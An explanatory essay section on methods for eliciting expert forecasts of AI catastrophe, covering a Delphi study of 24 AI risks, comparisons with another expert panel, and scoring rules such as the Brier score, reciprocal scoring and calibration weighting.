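### Common ground between two accounts of AI's future

A smaller attempt at agreement began with two widely read publications from April 2025. *AI 2027*, which Scott Alexander wrote with Daniel Kokotajlo and three others, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years and progress then speeds up greatly. In one of its two endings, AI kills everyone. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did, because people and organisations take decades to adapt.

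In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the *AI 2027* authors published a joint essay in the magazine *Asterisk* about their shared views. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it soon. They also agreed that nobody had solved the problem of aligning AI with human aims, and that AI should not control critical systems. They still disagreed about how soon strong AGI was likely to arrive, and whether automating AI research would lead to a sudden acceleration.

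Much of their agreement is therefore conditional, like the forecasts in the institute's surveys. This suggests that the two camps differ a good deal over when very capable AI will arrive, whereas the participants in the 2023 study agreed that it would probably come this century and differed over how dangerous it would be.

The five authors also agreed on some remedies, including making AI companies more transparent and governments better able to follow what those companies are doing. Politicians and think tanks usually disagree more about remedies than about forecasts. These authors supported the same policies despite very different forecasts, perhaps because better information is useful whichever side is right. But they wrote the essay to list common ground, so it leaves out the hardest step of Kahneman's method, which is designing a test that could prove one of them wrong.

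### Help from AI

The 2023 study took a lot of work to cover 22 people and one main question, and AI could reduce the work such projects require. Mellers, who had arbitrated between Kahneman and Hertwig, has worked on this with Tetlock and others. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues use AI to help opposing scientists with a dispute in psychology about how strongly members of minorities stand out to other people. Such a dispute suits the method because the two sides can run an experiment and see the result.

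Language models could also look for cruxes. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) instructs a model to divide a forecasting question into four to eight smaller ones, pick out those on which reasonable forecasters would disagree, and state the two opposing positions on each. This method could produce hundreds of candidate cruxes in the time one video call took in 2023, but it could also introduce its own slant, as the AI agents with assigned beliefs about immigration did.

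Researchers could test the cruxes a model suggests by asking new groups of sceptics and concerned participants for forecasts on them, then calculating the same two measures. A plausible crux could still score zero, as questions about economic growth and mandatory testing did for the median participants in 2023. A new crux would need to remove more than about 5% of the disagreement to beat the best shared crux from that study.

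## Structured elicitation and scoring

Adversarial collaborations take so many hours per person that they can include only a few people. *Structured elicitation*, a fixed procedure for collecting and combining expert judgements, can include hundreds. In its best-known form, the *Delphi method*, experts answer questions, see the group's anonymous answers and may then revise their own over several rounds. Experts in a June 2026 Delphi study gave far higher chances of catastrophe by 2030 than the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, but the two groups used "catastrophe" to mean very different events.

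### 272 experts and 24 risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report the judgements of 272 experts from 37 countries. They emailed people from a database they had compiled, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached others through professional networks, and let anyone apply through a public form. They could track responses only for the first two methods, through which 163 of 826 people took part. That suggests about 40% of the experts came through the networks or the form.

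To qualify, people needed either two years in a relevant job, such as at an AI lab, a safety organisation or a think tank, or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. Nearly everyone had worked on AI risk professionally. Only nine reported working for a leading AI company, compared with 102 at universities.

The 24 risks came from a list that combines 74 earlier frameworks, and ranged from toxic content to AI pursuing its own goals. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that it might cause by autumn 2030. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, three of which are in the table.

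| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| Minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
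| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test, because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. This left a gap in the scale, so an expert who expected a $50 billion loss had to choose between two levels that didn't fit.

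The first round took place in September 2025. In October and again in November, the experts saw anonymous comments, summaries and histograms of everyone's ratings, and could change their answers. In total, 214 experts completed all three rounds.

### What the headline means

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years under a "business as usual" scenario, in which nobody takes new measures against AI risks. They also rated a scenario in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the average probability of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest expected severity.

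| Risk | Business as usual | Cost-effective efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

It would be easy to conclude that the experts thought some catastrophe was almost certain. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

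$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 85\%.$$

But the risks overlap. A bioweapon designed with AI could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the risks overlapped completely, the overall chance would be 21.5%, the figure for the most likely one. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for an overall probability and warn readers not to infer a high one.

The survey team also says that 10% is only a convenient reference level, and that small changes to the scale could move a risk above or below it. However, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's summary page, argues that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under most risk-management frameworks. It then calls for enforceable rules and international coordination. The survey can't show that these would work, because it did not ask experts which measures would reduce the risks.

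### One million deaths or 800 million

On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert gave AI a 0.08% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if progress was slow and a 1% chance if it was rapid. The highest Delphi figure is about 270 times the slow-progress estimate and 20 times the rapid-progress one.

| | Delphi study | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths required | Over 1 million | Over 10% of humanity, about 800 million |
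| Other harms that qualify | $100 billion in losses, global loss of privacy, democratic collapse and others | None |
| Cause | One type of AI risk at a time | AI in general |
| Scenario | No new measures against AI risks | Slow or rapid AI progress |
| Published figure | Mean | Median |

Nobody knows how much rarer a disaster with 800 million deaths is than one with a million. Suppose that each tenfold increase in the death toll makes a disaster $r$ times less likely. Going from 1 million to 800 million takes about 2.9 such steps, so

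$$P(\text{800 million deaths}) = \frac{P(\text{1 million deaths})}{r^{2.9}}.$$

If $r$ is 3, the Delphi study's 21.5% becomes 0.9%, which is within the panel's range. If $r$ is 2, it becomes 2.9%, and if $r$ is 5, it becomes 0.2%. With $r$ at 3, the 12% for cost-effective efforts becomes 0.5%.

This calculation treats the 21.5% as if it referred only to deaths, but the financial threshold is much easier to reach than the death threshold. In written comments, one expert treated losses of $20 billion a year, about 0.02% of world output, as catastrophic, apparently by spreading $100 billion over the five years. The institute's panel also gave much higher estimates when 50 deaths or a $100 billion loss was enough to count.

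Using means instead of medians could widen the gap further. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 90%, the mean is 9.9% and the median is 1%. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about how likely the catastrophic outcomes were, so a minority with very high estimates may have raised the means.

However, each Delphi figure covers a single type of risk, while the panel's covers every way AI could cause a catastrophe. That difference alone would make the Delphi figures lower than the panel's. Even so, the definitions could plausibly account for the entire gap, so the gap is no evidence that either group was biased.

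The Delphi experts may still have been unusually worried. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more concerned than other experts, and that people may be especially concerned about their own specialities. For example, only the 34 or so participants who claimed expertise in AI's environmental harm rated it, and they gave it a 12% chance of catastrophe even with cost-effective efforts.

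Specialists weren't always more alarmed than other experts, though. Every expert also chose three top concerns from the full list. Overreliance on AI came eighth in that vote, but only 20th by severity when people who knew the subject rated it. This comparison is rough because the two questions differ. A better test would ask a random half of the experts to rate risks outside their fields.

### Learning or conformity

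Some experts changed their answers after seeing the group's. One wrote that "after further reflection" they now considered governments and regulators highly responsible for AI that works worse for some groups of people. Others kept their answers, including one who thought every kind of organisation was highly vulnerable to false information and wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating". Saeri and colleagues picked these comments as illustrations, so the comments don't show which reaction was more common. The main results give final ratings and don't measure how far answers changed between rounds.

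Such a measure would be hard to interpret anyway. Suppose every expert moves halfway towards the group's average in each revision, just to fit in. After two revisions, the standard deviation is a quarter of its original size and the average is unchanged. The group would look much more certain even though nobody had learned anything about AI. A persuasive new argument, by contrast, would often shift the average too.

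Moving towards the average can also be sensible for an expert who knows little about a question. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that a group's combined estimate is usually better than a typical member's.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by using questions that will soon have answers and showing some experts only the histogram and others only the arguments. If the histogram group converged just as much but became no more accurate, conformity would be the likely cause.

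Several details of the procedure could also have affected agreement. Anonymity stops people from deferring to a famous colleague, but they can still see what the majority thinks. The 58 experts who did not complete every round may have included many dissenters, in which case the rest would have agreed more without anyone changing their mind. On the other hand, the forms came filled in with each expert's earlier answers, which made it easy to leave them unchanged. An AI model summarized the comments, and one summary included the phrase "skepticism dominates" about possible remedies for misalignment. Experts could read the comments themselves, but a busy expert might have read only the summary.

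The catastrophe figures do not represent a consensus. Saeri and colleagues set a formal test of consensus for ratings of who was vulnerable and who was responsible, but not for the probabilities of harm.

### How a scoring rule discourages shading

Unlike the Delphi method, a *proper scoring rule* penalizes experts who exaggerate on purpose, because forecasters get their best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe. The most common one is the *Brier score*, where lower is better. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) defines it as the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

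Suppose an expert believes that an event has a 10% chance but is tempted to report 30% to draw attention to it.

| Reported probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | **0.09** |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

The expert expects 0.13 from reporting 30%, since $0.1 \times 0.49 + 0.9 \times 0.09 = 0.13$, and only 0.09 from being honest. In general, someone who believes $p$ and reports $q$ expects a score of

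$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the report. The second is the penalty for shading, which is zero only when $q = p$.

The expected penalty for shading a forecast is the square of the difference between the reported and believed probabilities, so a small amount of shading barely changes the score. Someone who believes a risk is 10% and reports 12% adds only 0.0004 to their expected penalty. Someone who believes the risk of extinction is 0.1% and reports 1% adds about 0.00008, despite exaggerating the risk tenfold.

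Forecasters may also have something to gain from the published number. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) points out that most research on scoring assumes that experts care only about their reward and not about how people use the forecast. Suppose an expert must pay $k$ dollars times their Brier score, and gains $b$ dollars, in proportion, for raising the published probability from 0 to 100%. Their best report is then

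$$q = p + \frac{b}{2k}.$$

If $k$ is $1,000 and the expert gains $4 for each percentage point in their forecast ($b$ = $400), someone who believes 10% does best by reporting 30%. The organisers would have to raise $k$ to $20,000 to reduce this 20-point overstatement to one point. A few thousand dollars in prizes can't outweigh the interests of a company with billions at stake, but might outweigh an academic's desire to be quoted.

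Prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes, have a similar weakness. Sarma and colleagues warn that people with a stake in AI companies may trade to move the price and influence public debate. Markets on distant events are especially easy to manipulate because few people trade in them.

Scoring doesn't directly correct sincere bias either. A person who has talked themselves into believing 30% expects the best score from reporting 30%. But if the questions resolve quickly, they will see their poor scores and may start to doubt their judgement.

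### Outcomes that come too late

With $k$ at $1,000, an expert who believes 10% but reports 30% loses $40 on average. If the payment isn't due until 2100, many of the forecasters will be dead by then, and at 5% interest that $40 is worth about $1 today.

The problem is worse if nobody could settle up after the event. Lehmann gives the example of a firm that asks an adviser for its chance of going bankrupt and will pay only if it survives. With the Brier score, the adviser's expected penalty shrinks to

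$$(1-p)\,q^2,$$

which is lowest when $q$ is zero, whatever the adviser believes. Forecasters who expected payment only if humanity survived would have the same incentive to report no risk of extinction. This would bias their forecasts downwards without any ideology at all.

Another problem with conditional forecasts is that at most one of the scenarios will happen. If AI progress is rapid, nobody will be able to score what the experts said about slow progress.

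Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, conclude that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to forecasting existential risk. They propose adding tests of how well people predict other forecasters' judgements. Those judgements could be about long-range scenarios, which questions would be most informative, and which measures would reduce the risk most.

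### Predicting other forecasters

In *reciprocal scoring*, organisers randomly divide forecasters into groups and reward each group for how close its median is to another group's median. They can pay everyone immediately, without waiting for the event. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that this could produce honest answers because, if each group expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the obvious one for them all to choose.

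Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method in *Reciprocal Scoring* on questions whose answers they could check. According to Lehmann, they recruited 1,284 people online for ten forecasting tasks and randomly assigned them to one of three groups. The first group had their forecasts scored against what happened, the second had to predict what a team of superforecasters would say, and the third had no reward for accuracy. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the third.

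This is promising, but Lehmann points out that the experiment did not test two similar groups predicting each other. The participants probably assumed that superforecasters knew better than they did, so trying to match them was much like trying to find the truth. No such trusted group exists for AI catastrophe. Karger and colleagues also used the method to estimate how policies would affect COVID-19 deaths, but nobody can check those answers.

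Rewards for agreement can also discourage people from using what only they know. In Lehmann's example, two players earn a reward if they give a photograph the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx has a better chance of earning it by writing just "lynx" if the other player probably won't know the species. An AI company employee who has seen unreleased results might believe that a breakthrough has a 60% chance by next year, but has an incentive to say 20% if outsiders are likely to say that. Comparing the medians of whole groups reduces this problem, but an insider's knowledge could still go unused if few others share it.

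Scoring forecasters on how well they predict each other would also fail to remove a bias they share. If organisers had split each camp in the 2023 adversarial collaboration in half and asked each half to predict the other's forecasts, both camps could have scored almost perfectly despite disagreeing widely with each other.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding honest answers that nobody can check, and does not yet recommend using any of them in science, policy or business. The evidence for them is sparse and weak. One reason is that most are so complicated that participants don't understand how to earn the reward, though reciprocal scoring is easy to explain.

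### Discussion and calibration questions

The IDEA protocol adds a conversation to the Delphi method. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

1. Each expert investigates the question alone and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess.
2. The experts see everyone's anonymous answers and discuss them with a facilitator, who asks for counterexamples and clears up ambiguous wording.
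3. Each expert makes a second private estimate.
4. The organisers combine the estimates mathematically, usually by averaging them, so the group doesn't have to agree.

The private second estimate makes it easier to disagree with a confident speaker. Researchers tried the protocol in a US intelligence forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015 and found that second estimates were generally more accurate than first ones. But those questions resolved fairly soon. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, months of discussion barely brought the two sides closer on AI.

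Another approach gives more weight to experts who do well on *calibration questions*, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. In the standard version, which the risk analyst Roger Cooke developed, experts give ranges for quantities in their own field. If an expert is 90% sure of each of 20 ranges, about 18 should contain the true value. An expert whose ranges contain it only 10 times is overconfident and gets less weight. Across dozens of studies, weighting experts this way usually beat a simple average of their answers, though by less when researchers tested it on questions they had not used to set the weights.

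The choice of calibration questions can change the result a lot. Suppose one expert puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 2% and another puts it at 30%. A simple average is 16%. If the first expert does better on questions about elections and earns 80% of the weight, the combined forecast is

$$0.8 \times 2\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 7.6\%.$$

If the second does better on questions about AI progress and earns the 80%, it is 24.4%. An organiser who wanted a particular answer could get closer to it by choosing the questions.

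Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment from 2021 to 2023 by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who compared forecasts of AI test scores. Steinhardt's predictions and those of the forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated, while a group of superforecasters underestimated progress the most. Machine-learning researchers improved in the second year, but the superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. In the 2022 tournament, however, experts and superforecasters were both too optimistic about climate technology, and experts were more so.

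Even with fair questions, giving more weight to accurate forecasters might change little. Accuracy on that tournament's short-run questions was almost unrelated to views on long-run risks, so this weighting would leave the group's estimate of extinction risk roughly unchanged. Sarma and colleagues say that weighting by track record can substantially improve short-run forecasts, but that nobody yet knows how to extend it to long-run ones.

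### Which method addresses which bias

The table covers four ways a forecast could go wrong. Forecasters may misreport their beliefs, sincerely believe what suits them, answer slanted questions, or belong to an unrepresentative group.

| Method | Dishonest reporting | Motivated belief | Biased questions | Biased selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi rounds | Partly, by removing pressure to please an employer | Partly, if experts take opposing arguments seriously | Slightly, through comments | No |
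| Brier score | **Yes**, if the outcome comes soon and outside stakes are small | Partly, through feedback | No | No |
| Reciprocal scoring | **Yes**, if the other group is honest | Only if the other group doesn't share the bias | No | No |
| IDEA protocol | Partly, through private estimates | Partly, through counterexamples | Partly, by clarifying wording | Only if organisers recruit a varied group |
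| Calibration weighting | Little | Partly, if the bias also affects the calibration questions | No, and it adds more questions to choose | Partly, by reweighting those who took part |

Most of these methods apply to the answers, so they do little about who chose the questions or who agreed to respond. Organisers can address both problems more directly by letting people who disagree write the questions together, as in an adversarial collaboration, and by inviting a random sample of a field instead of accepting volunteers. They could also pay enough to persuade people who don't care much about AI risk to take part.

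Sarma and colleagues recommend tournaments on AI milestones that are six to 24 months away, with separate accuracy records for AI researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. They want the questions to have standard wording and resolution rules. They also think forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and that outsiders should try to break the most influential forecasting models.

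They write that "structured disagreement matters more than consensus", the usual aim of a Delphi study, because a policymaker needs to know whether experts differ over facts, theories or values. Saeri and colleagues provide some of this information in their Delphi study. They judge that their experts' disagreements about who is vulnerable are mostly factual, while those about who is responsible are mostly moral, so more data would mainly help with the disagreements about vulnerability.

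Sarma and colleagues suggest that policymakers use forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, rather than plan around a single number. They also recommend asking conditional questions about specific decisions, such as how a new policy would change the risk. The Delphi study's two scenarios are a step in this direction, but one expert could read "cost-effective efforts" as a voluntary code and another as a licensing law. A government could not tell from the answers which the experts thought would work.
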